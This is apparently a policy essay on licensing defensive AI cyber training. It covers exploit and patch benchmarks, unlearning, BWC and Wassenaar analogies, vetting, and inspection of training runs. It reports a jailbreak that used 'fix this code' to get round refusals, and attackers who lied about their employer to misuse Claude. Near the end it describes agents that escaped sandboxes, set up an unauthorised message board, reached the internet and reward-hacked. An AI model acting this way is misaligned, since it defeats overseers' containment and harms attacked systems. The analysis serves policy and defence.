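The models were nearly equal at patching flaws but differed widely at finding them. Removing the cost limit raised Opus 4.6's rate of finding and triggering flaws by 27 percentage points and its patching rate by less than two. Part of the apparent skill at finding flaws therefore comes from longer searches, which defenders could pay for during a halt without training a model.

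In *ExploitGym*, Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026) gave agents an input that triggered a flaw and asked them to turn it into an exploit that ran unauthorised code, a step that a defender could skip. With some common protections switched off, Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 of 898 flaws, GPT-5.5 on 120 and Opus 4.6 on only 15. Not all of the flaws can be exploited in this way, and the researchers told Epoch AI that perhaps 60 to 70 percent can. Even among those, Opus 4.6 succeeded less than 3 percent of the time, although it could find and trigger flaws in most of the programs that Shi and colleagues gave it.

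So a model can be good at finding memory flaws and poor at exploiting them, but newer models don't have this weakness. When Lee and Brumley tested eight publicly available models in May 2026, only one was able to run its own code, and it did so on only one of 41 flaws. Mythos Preview did so on 18. Later that year, OpenAI reported scores of 78.5 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 100 percent for GPT-6 Astra on the same test, according to the security company Penligent. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges in a different set of attacks against real systems, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

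The leading models are much closer together on defence. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues planted flaws in real open-source projects and asked agents to find and repair them, without saying what or where they were. In November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 did best, succeeding on 67 percent of attempts, and GPT-6 Astra came fourth with 64 percent. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash reached 58 percent at four cents an attempt, against $3.87 for GPT-6 Astra. These scores count refusals as failures, so they may understate the skill of models with strict safeguards. But they give no sign that a model has to lead on attack to be among the best at defence.

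Most of the evidence for a gap between finding flaws and exploiting them comes from memory flaws, often in software with several layers of protection. The gap is probably much smaller for mistakes like Lunary's, where confirming the flaw means carrying out the attack. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, which included many such mistakes, models from 2025 exploited between a third and two thirds of the flaws when given the full report.

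### Where exploit skill comes from

A model may learn to exploit flaws even if its developer doesn't train it to. Mythos Preview acquired its cyber skill without specific training, and Carlini and colleagues say the same general improvements made it better at both patching and exploiting.

Only a month before they announced Mythos Preview, Anthropic's researchers described Opus 4.6 as far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. They gave both models a set of flaws that Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox's JavaScript engine. Opus 4.6 produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview produced 181. Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests, most of which measured exploit skill, and estimated that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the earlier trend. It found much less evidence of a jump in finding flaws, because companies were also spending far more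 on the search.

Results from a later pair of models give more support to the idea that finding flaws can be separated from exploiting them. According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic deliberately withheld cyber-focused training from Claude Opus 5, as it had from Opus 4.8. In Anthropic's tests on open-source software, Opus 5 found flaws 79.4 percent of the time, nearly matching the 80 percent for Claude Mythos 5, the company's most capable model for cyber work. But Opus 5 produced working exploits for only 4 challenges, compared with 13 for Mythos 5.

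That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training. According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic presented Opus 5 as a cheaper alternative to its top general-purpose model, so the two models probably differ in other ways that affect exploit skill. In its own assessment, Anthropic says that Opus 5 is better at cyber tasks than Opus 4.8 and attributes its cyber skill to general progress. Withholding cyber training may have delayed exploit skill in these models, but Mythos Preview shows that a more capable model can acquire the skill without that training.

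### Filtering the training data

A stricter version of the same idea is to remove exploit code, attack write-ups and similar material from the data before training. The best-known evidence for such filtering comes from biology. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) removed text related to biological threats from the pre-training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models did no worse on unrelated tests, and their lack of knowledge about these threats withstood 10,000 steps of further training on the missing material. However, they could still use dangerous information given in the prompt.

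Filtering would probably work less well for exploits. A model can work out a good deal about exploits from knowing how programs behave, whereas it can't easily deduce an obscure laboratory fact it has never read. Wang and colleagues describe exploitation as reasoning about memory, following a program's instructions as they run, and adapting over many steps. Programmers use much of the same knowledge to debug ordinary software, so a filter strict enough to remove it would also damage the model's ability to find and repair flaws. A looser filter would leave most of that knowledge in place, and an attacker could supply the missing techniques in a prompt.

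The hypothetical developer's model finished pre-training before the halt, so it has already learned from any exploit material in the data. The developer could filter only the data it adds in the new run of 3×10^23 FLOP. To filter everything, it would have to train a new model from scratch and give up the old one's skill with code.

### Removing the skill afterwards

The developer could instead try to remove exploit skill from the finished model, which researchers call unlearning. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, adjusted a model's weights so that its answers to multiple-choice questions on hazardous cyber knowledge fell to nearly the level of guessing. The model's general scores barely changed, but it also lost introductory knowledge of computer security, which a defender would want to keep.

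*An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024) found that further training on ten unrelated examples could restore most of the knowledge this method had suppressed. The method had apparently made the knowledge harder to reach without erasing it. Both papers tested much weaker models than today's, and mainly tested what the models knew. Writing an exploit also takes planning and experimentation, skills that are harder to remove without harming the model's other work.

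Anthropic tried something related while training Claude Opus 4.7, a large commercial model. ITPro reports that the company experimented with ways to "differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities, meaning to reduce them more than its other abilities. *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a post by the blogger thezvi, concludes from Anthropic's published assessment that the model's cyber skill was similar to that of Opus 4.6. If so, the effort may have cancelled out the cyber gains that would otherwise have come with a generally stronger model.

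The effect looks larger in tests by Wang and colleagues, where Opus 4.7 produced 7 successful exploits and Opus 4.6 produced 15. But Opus 4.7's attempts lasted 14 minutes on average, compared with 67 for Opus 4.6. Opus 4.7's successful attempts averaged 22 minutes, so many of its attempts probably ended too early to have had much chance. A model that gives up or declines may still have the skill, and an attacker with the weights could train it to keep going.

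SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic also blocks customers from using Opus 5 to generate exploits, simulate attacks or search for flaws in compiled programs, which lack readable source code. Searching source code is allowed. This is a sensible dividing line, because defenders usually have the source code of their own software and attackers often don't. Open-source software is an exception, since everyone has the code. The restrictions also apply only to the version that Anthropic runs, so a thief with the model's weights could run it without them.

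The MIRI draft treaty would make it easy to legally reverse any removal of exploit skills, because it allows anyone to give an existing model up to 10^22 FLOP of further training without approval. That is a thirtieth of the compute used in the developer's run, but far more than training on ten examples would take.

### Training only on patches

Patching is the step furthest from attack, so a reward for patches alone is the most promising way to separate the skills. What the model learned would depend on what the developer supplied with each task. If every task came with a crashing input and a crash report, as in the easier setting used by Shi and colleagues, the model would get no direct practice at finding or confirming flaws and would learn little about which ones matter most. If the developer supplied only the code, the model would have to learn to find flaws before it could earn any reward.

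A weak check would also teach the model to write poor patches. *PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a flaw in mruby, a small version of the Ruby programming language. One part of mruby translates a program into simpler instructions, and another runs them. The first sometimes prepared data incorrectly, which made the second crash. An AI agent added a check where the crash occurred. This stopped the reported crash, but mruby still prepared the data incorrectly, and similar operations could still make it misread memory.

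Shen and colleagues tested 11 agents on 213 tasks chosen to expose such shallow repairs. The best three agents stopped the original crash more than 97 percent of the time. When the researchers tried other inputs that triggered the same flaw, success fell to between 75 and 82 percent. It fell to about half when they also checked that the program still behaved correctly. Testing against only the original crash overstated the agents' success by a factor of 1.83 on average. If a developer used that test as the reward, a shallow patch and a proper repair would both earn the full reward, so training would not favor the repair.

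*Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, by Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, also found that shallow repairs were common when GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 were asked to fix six serious and complicated flaws. Both models rarely produced a complete repair that left the program's behaviour intact. Their patches often covered only some of the vulnerable code or added a fragile check that satisfied the tests.

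None of these studies trained a model on patches and then measured its exploit skill, so how far the two skills can be separated is still a guess. To repair a flaw well, a model must understand its cause, and that understanding would also help an attacker. But patch training wouldn't have to include the difficult steps between crashing a program and taking full control of the machine. It would probably add less exploit skill than training on attacks would, though it might still add some.

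### How a patch can guide an attacker

A model that could only write patches would still produce something useful to attackers. If a patch adds a missing length check, anyone who compares the old and new versions can see where the check was missing and infer what happens without it. They no longer have to search the whole program for a flaw, and an attack on that flaw will work on every machine that hasn't installed the update.

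Lee and Brumley gave the models in their test the patch for each flaw, to imitate an attacker in this position. Most of those models could trigger the flaw but not take control. But six months later, Lee (2026) reported in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* that GLM 5.3, a model anyone can download, had built working exploits for six releases of Firefox. It worked from security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users. Each exploit cost about $1,000 and required only one click from the victim.

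GLM 5.3 came last of the 11 models that Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues tested on finding and repairing flaws. A model that is weak at defense can thus be a capable attacker when it can use someone else's patch to locate the flaw. Attackers appear to have noticed this, since *Google Finds AI Tool Turning Security Patches Into Exploits* (Laurente-Ticong, 2026) reports that Google discovered an AI system designed to turn patches into exploits.

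A halt wouldn't remove GLM 5.3 from the computers that already have it, so attackers could still use it. If the developer's new model led to 200 additional patches for open-source software, each patch would also give attackers a clue about the flaw it fixed. The patches would still be worth having where users installed them quickly. On devices that rarely receive updates, they could leave people worse off than if nobody had found the flaws.

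### What the developer could separate

Attackers and defenders use nearly the same capability to read code, suspect a flaw and trigger it. When triggering the flaw does the damage, that capability is enough for the whole attack. Writing patches is a different capability. Taking control of well-protected software was also different until recently, as models that were good at finding flaws could seldom do it.

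How much this helps the developer depends on which old model it wants to train. A model like Opus 4.6 can find many flaws but exploit few of the difficult ones, and carefully chosen rewards might preserve some of that difference. A model like GPT-6 Astra is already skilled at exploiting flaws. The developer could avoid adding to that skill, but no published method would reliably remove it.

The developer first described its run as training to find flaws, which is the part of defensive work that overlaps most with attack. The developer would have a better case for a licence if it gave the model known crashes and rewarded it for complete, well-tested repairs. Such a run would add less to the model's ability to attack and would also address the shortage of reliable patches.

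## How could a defensive purpose be certified?

Even if a developer rewarded its model only for complete repairs, other states would still have to trust that it wanted the model for defence. Under the MIRI draft, the Director-General would have to judge the training run safe, and the United States and China could each veto that judgement. They could consider the developer's stated purpose, who will hold and use the model, or what those people do with it.

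| Test | Evidence it needs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Declared purpose | A written statement, supported by plans, budgets and equipment | An attacker can write the same statement, and an honest defender may need equipment that looks suspicious |
| Identity | Proof of who the holder or user is, who owns or employs them, and their record | Checks admit some hostile applicants and refuse some honest ones |
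| Observed conduct | Records of requests, outputs and targets | Attack and defence can look alike until late in the process |

### A treaty built on purpose

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, was the first treaty to ban an entire class of weapons. Article I uses a general purpose criterion, a rule that forbids or permits an activity according to its purpose rather than a list of objects. The negotiators couldn't ban dangerous germs outright, because doctors need them to develop vaccines and armies need them to test protective equipment.

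The article's first paragraph forbids states to develop, produce, stockpile or keep biological agents or toxins of types and in quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". Prophylactic work prevents disease, for example with vaccines. Protective work covers masks, detectors and other defences against attack. The second paragraph bans weapons, equipment and means of delivery designed to use such agents "for hostile purposes or in armed conflict".

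This wording covers germs that nobody had discovered or engineered in 1972, whereas a list of germs would have needed constant revision. A list of forbidden hacking techniques would go out of date even faster.

The mention of quantities also gives an investigator something to measure. A laboratory testing a vaccine might need a few grams of anthrax but could hardly justify several tonnes. AI models lack this difference in scale, because the same set of weights can serve a defender or an attacker, and either can copy it as often as they like.

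### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union was one of the convention's three depositaries, the governments that keep its official texts, and it violated the convention from the start. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, a network of institutes presented as a civilian drug and vaccine organisation. Some of the staff did work on vaccines and medicines, while others turned anthrax, plague and smallpox into weapons. Together with the military's own laboratories, the programme employed tens of thousands of people.

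In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. Some Western scientists, including the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, found that plausible. In the 1990s Meselson led an investigation in the city, which showed that most victims had been in a narrow zone downwind of the site.

The outside world learned about Biopreparat mainly from people who had helped run it. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. When American and British experts visited several sites in 1991, their hosts said suspicious equipment was for defensive or civilian research. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the programme in 1992.

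The cover story lasted so long partly because some of it was true. A dishonest licensee could likewise train one model to write useful patches, as declared, and send them to maintainers, while secretly using the same staff and computers to train a second model on exploits.

### The American projects reported in 2001

A state may also alarm others even when its purpose is defensive. In September 2001 The New York Times revealed three secret American projects. In Clear Vision, the CIA built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomblet. In Bacchus, a Pentagon agency bought commercial equipment to see whether terrorists could assemble a small germ factory without attracting attention. In Jefferson, the Defense Intelligence Agency planned to reproduce an anthrax strain that Russian scientists had modified, to find out whether the American vaccine worked against it.

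Officials argued that they couldn't protect people from a weapon without understanding it. The bomblet had no fuse, and the testers filled it with a harmless substitute.

Critics replied that Article I allows for protective work in its paragraph on germs and toxins, but not in its paragraph on weapons. The projects' defenders could answer that a copy built for testing isn't designed for hostile purposes. The defenders' reading fits the words better, but it would let a state build almost any biological weapon it claimed to be studying. The United States had also left the projects out of the annual declarations that are supposed to reassure other parties about its defence work, which made its intentions harder to believe.

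A cyber licensee could face the same problem if another state's intelligence service discovered its collection of exploits without knowing that the licensee kept them to test patches.

### A ban without inspectors

The convention provides no way to settle such doubts. It has no inspectorate and no routine inspections. Under Article V, a state that suspects another can ask for consultations. Under Article VI, it can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the accused state may have a veto.

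Negotiators spent more than six years on a protocol that would have added declarations and laboratory visits. The United States rejected it in July 2001, about six weeks before the newspaper's report. It argued that the measures wouldn't catch cheats and would expose biodefence and commercial secrets. A licensee could likewise object that similar measures would expose its model's weights and its collection of exploits.

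In 2022 Russia made the first formal complaint under Article VI of the Biological Weapons Convention, accusing the United States of military biological work in Ukrainian laboratories. The United States said the laboratories protected public health. The Security Council rejected Russia's proposed investigation, with two votes in favour, three against and ten abstentions. Many governments thought the accusation absurd, but the convention had no trusted body that could inspect the laboratories and disprove it. An honest licensee would therefore benefit from inspection too. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which also permits or bans activities according to their purpose, does have inspectors.

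### Export rules for hacking tools

Cyber export law has had to make the same distinction. The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of 42 states that agree on lists of weapons and dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses). Each member applies the lists through its own export laws. In 2013 the group added controls related to "intrusion software".

The definition of intrusion software covers software that avoids detection or defeats a computer's protections. The software must also either take or change data, or make a program run instructions from outside. Many exploits fit this description. The controls cover systems and software specially designed to create, deliver or control intrusion software, and the technical information ("technology") needed to develop it. They don't cover the intrusion software itself.

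The last category caused trouble because a researcher who explained an exploit to a software maintainer in another country could be exporting controlled technology. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who later helped renegotiate the rules, writes in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the 2013 wording inadvertently put vulnerability disclosure, incident response and coordinated defence under export controls. Defenders could have waited weeks for permission to warn one another of an attack.

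In December 2017 the members excluded vulnerability disclosure and cyber incident response from the technology controls. They define vulnerability disclosure as identifying a flaw, reporting it to the people or organisations responsible for fixing it or coordinating the fix, or analysing it with them, in order to resolve it. Cyber incident response means exchanging necessary information about an incident with those responsible for dealing with it.

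These exclusions are better drafted than a bare allowance for "defensive purposes", because they depend partly on who receives the information. An investigator can check whether a researcher sent an exploit to the software's maintainers or to a broker who buys exploits for spies. But the exclusions apply to information and don't exempt the controlled tools themselves.

A US licence exception for those tools, called Authorized Cybersecurity Exports, took effect in March 2022. It lets companies send many controlled cyber products abroad without applying for a licence each time, but it excludes some destinations and users. For example, companies generally can't use it to supply the Chinese government. They can use it to supply some private users in China, including banks, insurers and hospitals, and to share material there for vulnerability disclosure or incident response.

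The exception also has a test of purpose. It doesn't apply if the exporter knows, or has reason to know, that somebody will use the product to interfere with a computer system without permission from its owner, operator or administrator. An exporter can't satisfy this test by deliberately ignoring warning signs. But a customer with a convincing story can deceive an honest exporter, and the exporter may never learn what the customer did with the product.

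Neither set of rules would fit AI well. The controls apply to tools "specially designed" for intrusion, but Anthropic didn't specially train Mythos Preview for cyber work, so a control based on the maker's intent could miss one of the most capable attacking tools. Export law also applies when someone transfers a product, whereas regulators under a halt would have to judge a model before it existed. Correcting the wording of the controls also took four years. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* argues that such regimes can't keep up with AI, because they have many members, decide by consensus and update their lists slowly.

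### Choosing trusted partners

If purpose is hard to prove, governments can look at who wants the model instead. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It tells agencies to create a classified process for testing the cyber skills of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

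The order also calls for a voluntary framework. Under it, a developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", and can work with the government to choose those partners. The partners get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure, such as power grids and banks. The order contains no criteria for choosing them. It states that nothing in this part authorises a mandatory licence for developing or releasing AI models.

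Officials discussed the resulting framework with AI companies on 4 August, but the White House chose not to publish it. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it was unclear who would count as a trusted partner, or whether any foreign government could. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) notes that the framework was still secret in mid-October.

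Unpublished criteria easily raise suspicions of favouritism that are hard to disprove. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning think tank Center for American Progress, describes a hypothetical abuse in which an administration secretly gives early access to the Republican National Committee and refuses it to the Democratic National Committee. Favouritism towards well-connected companies is more likely. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) warns that partners may be chosen for their existing contacts in government or industry, which would put smaller infrastructure companies at a disadvantage.

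The federation cites the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative as a precedent. The US cybersecurity agency CISA set it up in 2021 to bring government and industry together, but never published clear criteria for joining. The first members were mostly large cloud and security companies, and CISA's advisers later asked for more openness about membership. The federation wants NIST, the US standards agency, to consult the public and then publish criteria based on what an organisation does.

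Publishing the criteria would also help hostile applicants prepare. An inspectorate could reduce that problem by publishing what applicants must prove but keeping some of its checking methods secret. Honest applicants could then appeal against a refusal without dishonest ones knowing exactly which records the inspectors would compare.

The parties to an international licensing scheme also wouldn't trust the same people to certify a defensive purpose. The NSA, for example, defends American networks but also spies on foreign ones. China might therefore see a laboratory that the NSA recommended as very dangerous, even if the United States considered it very safe.

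### What company vetting has shown

AI companies were vetting security users before the government became involved. Anthropic chose the partners in Project Glasswing, and OpenAI has a scheme called Trusted Access for Cyber. In *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, the British defence think tank RUSI says there are good arguments for giving vetted experts more capable versions of AI models. But it also says each company has made up its own rules, and some security researchers don't understand what kind of access they have.

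Vetting also tends to favour organisations that are already well defended. A small hospital, for example, has no security team to support its application. Moussouris argues in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* that most of the organisations in greatest need of AI's help will never qualify for Mythos.

Governments have since taken a larger part in these choices. At the government's request, OpenAI limited its June 2026 preview of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose participation it had disclosed to officials. In July, unnamed sources told CNBC that the administration was now deciding which organisations got access to the most advanced models from OpenAI and Anthropic (Constantin, 2026, *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*). The White House said participation was voluntary.

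People can also lie about who they are. In late 2025 Anthropic described an operation in which a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude to attack about thirty targets. The attackers told the model that it worked for a legitimate security company and was carrying out defensive tests. They also broke the operation into small tasks that each looked harmless on their own. The model could rely only on what the attackers told it, but a proper identity check might have exposed the false employer.

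### How many mistakes would vetting make?

Suppose 2,000 people apply to use a licensed model and 1 percent of them are hostile. Vetting catches 90 percent of the hostile applicants and wrongly rejects 5 percent of the honest ones. These rates are invented, but the calculation works for any others:

hostile users admitted = 2,000 × 0.01 × (1 − 0.90) = 2

honest users refused = 2,000 × 0.99 × 0.05 = 99

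| | Applied | Admitted | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 20 | 2 | 18 |
| Honest | 1,980 | 1,881 | 99 |
| Total | 2,000 | 1,883 | 117 |

About 85 percent of the people refused are honest, even though the check wrongly refuses only one honest applicant in twenty, because honest applicants far outnumber attackers. A refusal is therefore weak evidence that somebody is an attacker, and the inspectorate should offer appeals.

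Allowing appeals would let in more hostile applicants as well as more honest ones. Suppose all 117 rejected applicants try again, and the second check is as accurate as the first and makes its mistakes independently. About 94 of the 99 honest applicants would get in, leaving 5 wrongly refused. The expected number of hostile applicants admitted would also rise by 1.8, almost doubling. In practice, an honest applicant should find it easier to produce better evidence the second time, but a skilled impostor may learn from the first refusal.

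Whether two hostile users are tolerable depends on what they receive. If the model runs on the developer's computers, the developer can watch what they ask it to do and close their accounts. If they receive the weights, one of them can defeat the whole system by passing copies to everybody who was refused. The two who get in are also unlikely to be typical of the original twenty, because a foreign intelligence service, unlike a teenage hacker, can create a real company with real employees.

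The calculation is less useful for choosing who may train a model. Only a few organisations could carry out a 3×10^23 FLOP training run, and governments already know most of them. The parties would worry more about a disloyal employee, a theft, or an order from the licensee's own government to hand over the model, and a background check before training can't rule those out.

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

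Conduct may not be a better guide to purpose than promises or credentials, because people can disagree about how to interpret it. In June 2026 the US government acted against two AI models because of what one of them had done, and security experts disagreed with the government about whether that conduct was dangerous.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small number of Glasswing partners could use it. Anthropic therefore judged the public by their requests and the partners by their identity.

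Three days later the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. US export controls can treat sharing technology with a foreigner as an export even when nothing leaves the country. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

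Anthropic couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it couldn't apply even the directive's simple identity test and shut both models down for everyone. The test was also crude, because it excluded security experts in allied countries but would have let an American criminal keep access if Anthropic had been able to apply it.

### Was "fix this code" a defensive request?

The government acted after learning of a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The report isn't public. Anthropic asked Moussouris to review it, and she believed she was the only outside expert who had read it. She said Anthropic wasn't paying her, according to an article in The Atlantic quoted by Willison (2026).

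According to Moussouris, the researchers used open-source code with known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. Fable 5 refused when they asked it to review the code for security issues, but complied when they asked it to "fix this code". They then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts for testing the patches.

Moussouris considers this ordinary defensive work, and argues that removing the model's ability to do it would make the model worse at defence. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* reports that nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter asking the government to reverse its decision.

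But people familiar with Amazon's concerns told Axios that the concerns centred on Fable's ability to write proofs of concept. Anthropic's first statement had mentioned only the identification of minor, known vulnerabilities. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) acknowledged that in one case the model had produced code showing how to exploit a flaw.

Moussouris's test scripts and Anthropic's exploit demonstration may well be much the same thing. A good test of a patch sends the program the input that used to trigger the flaw, so the test is also a proof of concept. Reading the request more carefully wouldn't have distinguished the two.

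Alex Stamos, who organised the letter, proposed a more useful distinction, based on what the model can do, which somebody can test, rather than on what the user wants. He told Axios, in *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model*, that a proof of concept can be a blueprint for an attack, but that only the Mythos models could turn one into a complete attack without human help. He also said that a user could not give Fable the entire Linux kernel and ask for all its flaws.

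Anthropic's comparison with other models also weakens the government's case. Anthropic found that less capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. Every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but the open letter made a similar argument, and the newsletter Resilient Cyber reports that Amazon found the same behaviour in every leading model it tested.

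On this evidence, the prompts were defensive in form and gave attackers little they couldn't get elsewhere. The government may have had other reasons, such as the concerns about Chinese access to Mythos that Axios mentions. Officials never published a full explanation, so outsiders couldn't have known whether the government had evidence that Amazon's method worked for more serious attacks.

### The cost of the remedy

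The government restored access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases. Government testers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation agreed that the safeguards were extremely strong.

The classifier also blocked harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic had accepted this kind of error from the start. It sorts requests into benign, ambiguous and harmful ones, and puts searching for vulnerabilities in the ambiguous group. Fable 5 blocks the harmful and ambiguous requests, plus some that are probably benign, to leave a margin of safety.

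A blocked request goes to Opus 4.8 instead, which is one of the models that could find the flaws described in Amazon's report, so the block denied an attacker almost nothing for those flaws. The block may matter more for harder flaws that only the stronger model can find, but defenders also need the stronger model most for those.

Moussouris says the new safeguards slow defenders down while attackers turn to other models. She also fears that every American developer will now add oversensitive filters to avoid similar treatment. A licensee might likewise make its model too cautious if it could lose its licence over an ambiguous result. The model would then refuse to test its own patches, and more of them would fail.

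### Authorisation and added danger

Permission from a system's owner is better evidence of a defensive purpose than the wording of a request. A hired tester and a criminal may use the same exploit, but only the tester has the owner's agreement. Disclose.io, which campaigns for legal protection for security researchers, reviewed American state laws and bills in *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026). It found that most require large developers to plan for AI-assisted cyberattacks without distinguishing authorised access from unauthorised access.

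Connecticut's law is an exception. It defines a cyberattack as access without authorisation, or beyond it, that damages a system or its data or makes them unavailable, so an authorised test isn't a cyberattack. But none of the ten measures includes a safe harbour, a rule that would stop developers from treating such a test as misuse, so developers still have a reason to refuse when they are unsure.

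Requiring authorisation also leaves a gap, because nobody needs permission to download open-source code and search a private copy for flaws. An attacker can do all the preparation this way and access somebody else's system only on the day of the attack. A rule based on permission would apply only to that last step, after the attacker had already used the model to prepare.

Anthropic's proposed scale rates jailbreaks, which are methods of getting around a model's safeguards, without considering purpose. It scores a jailbreak on how much capability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily somebody could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find the method. Amazon's technique would score low on added capability, since weaker models could do the same. It might score high on how easily others could find it, because "fix this code" is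 easy to think of.

An inspectorate could use a similar scale to judge a licensee's model, by assessing what it lets an attacker do that the best existing model doesn't. This would be fairer to the licensee than failing its model for producing any proof of concept, and inspectors from rival states could repeat the tests. But the tests would measure danger rather than purpose, so a model built with the best intentions could fail while a weak one from a dishonest developer passed.

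### A certificate for the flaw-finding run

The developer's request for 3×10^23 FLOP would have a poor chance of approval if its certificate described the training only as "for defensive purposes", because every party could accept that phrase and mean something different by it. The American projects of 2001 caused a dispute even under a treaty with more precise wording.

The certificate could instead contain claims that someone could prove false. The developer might declare that it will reward the model for complete patches and never for a working exploit, that the exploits used for grading will stay in the grading software, and that only named people may use the finished model. It might also commit to sending the details of each flaw only to those responsible for repairing it, as in Wassenaar's definition of disclosure. If inspectors then found a training task that rewarded the model for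 taking control of a browser, the developer would have broken its licence, whatever its reasons.

These claims would use all three tests, but none would require an inspector to judge the developer's intentions. They would also be easier for rivals to agree on. China would only have to believe that an American laboratory was training on the tasks it had declared, not that the laboratory was friendly.

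The certificate still could not cover what happened after the licence ended. A government might take over the laboratory, or leave the agreement and use the model for attack. If the developer had kept every promise, the model might be worse at writing exploits than one trained for that purpose, but a government that no longer cared about the rules could train it further.

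## How could inspectors check a licensed training run?

To check the certificate's claims about the developer's run of 3×10^23 FLOP, inspectors would have to find out what the model trained on, whether it stayed inside its test environment and who had copies of it afterwards. The MIRI draft has a procedure for approving and monitoring large training runs, but Scher and colleagues didn't design it for cyber training, so a cyber licence would need extra rules at nearly every stage.

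### The application

Under Article IV, the developer's government would have to report the run to the Coalition Technical Body before training began, and include all the training code and data and an estimate of the FLOP. The body's staff would examine the data under supervision, at the facility or through a secure system. They could refuse the run if the developer didn't show them enough.

For reinforcement learning, the developer would submit software projects with known flaws, inputs that trigger those flaws, and the program that grades each patch. Inspectors should read the grading program most closely because it determines which behaviour training strengthens, and a small edit could make it reward exploits instead of repairs. The draft lets a developer make minor changes during a run if the technical body has approved them beforehand and the developer reports them, but a cyber licence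 should require a new review before any change to the grading program.

Inspectors would also check that the code uses only techniques on the approved list. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests automating this review so that the code stays private. But the same technique can teach a model to repair a browser or to break into one, so the licence would also need a list of approved tasks.

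Training could start only after an American and a Chinese inspector, both permanently stationed at the facility, had approved it in writing. Either could refuse or demand changes. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission already keeps two permanent inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant, as Scher and colleagues point out. Amodei proposes embedded evaluators for AI companies and has already committed Anthropic to admitting them. They would examine its training processes as well as its finished models.

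Cyber data make this access risky. The grading program contains working exploits, and an inspector who reads one learns how to attack any machine that lacks the patch. Article IV forbids inspectors from taking data away, but they can remember a technique. Article X also requires the technical body to pass everything it receives to the American and Chinese governments. The developer could reduce the risk by training only on flaws that maintainers patched long ago and that most users no longer have. Foreign inspectors would then learn little that their own intelligence services didn't already know.

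### What went wrong at OpenAI

The draft has no specific rules for containing a model while it trains. The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident shows why a cyber licence would need them.

AI developers usually let a model attempt its tasks in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer that limits what the model can affect. At OpenAI, many copies of a model worked at once as agents, each in its own sandbox. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents escaped this isolation during training runs in May, two months before the attack on Hugging Face.

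The first escapes began during non-cyber tasks. On 8 May an agent working on a spreadsheet needed online files it couldn't reach, so it tried to get to the internet through a shared service that supplied software packages. On 12 May another agent left a note on that service asking for a missing scientific file. More agents found the notes and added their own, creating a message board that nobody at OpenAI had authorised. By 26 May some agents had reached the internet.

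The attack grew out of ExploitGym, Wang and colleagues' test of exploit-writing. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident. Agents looked for the answers elsewhere, including on Hugging Face. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means earning a reward without doing the task as intended.

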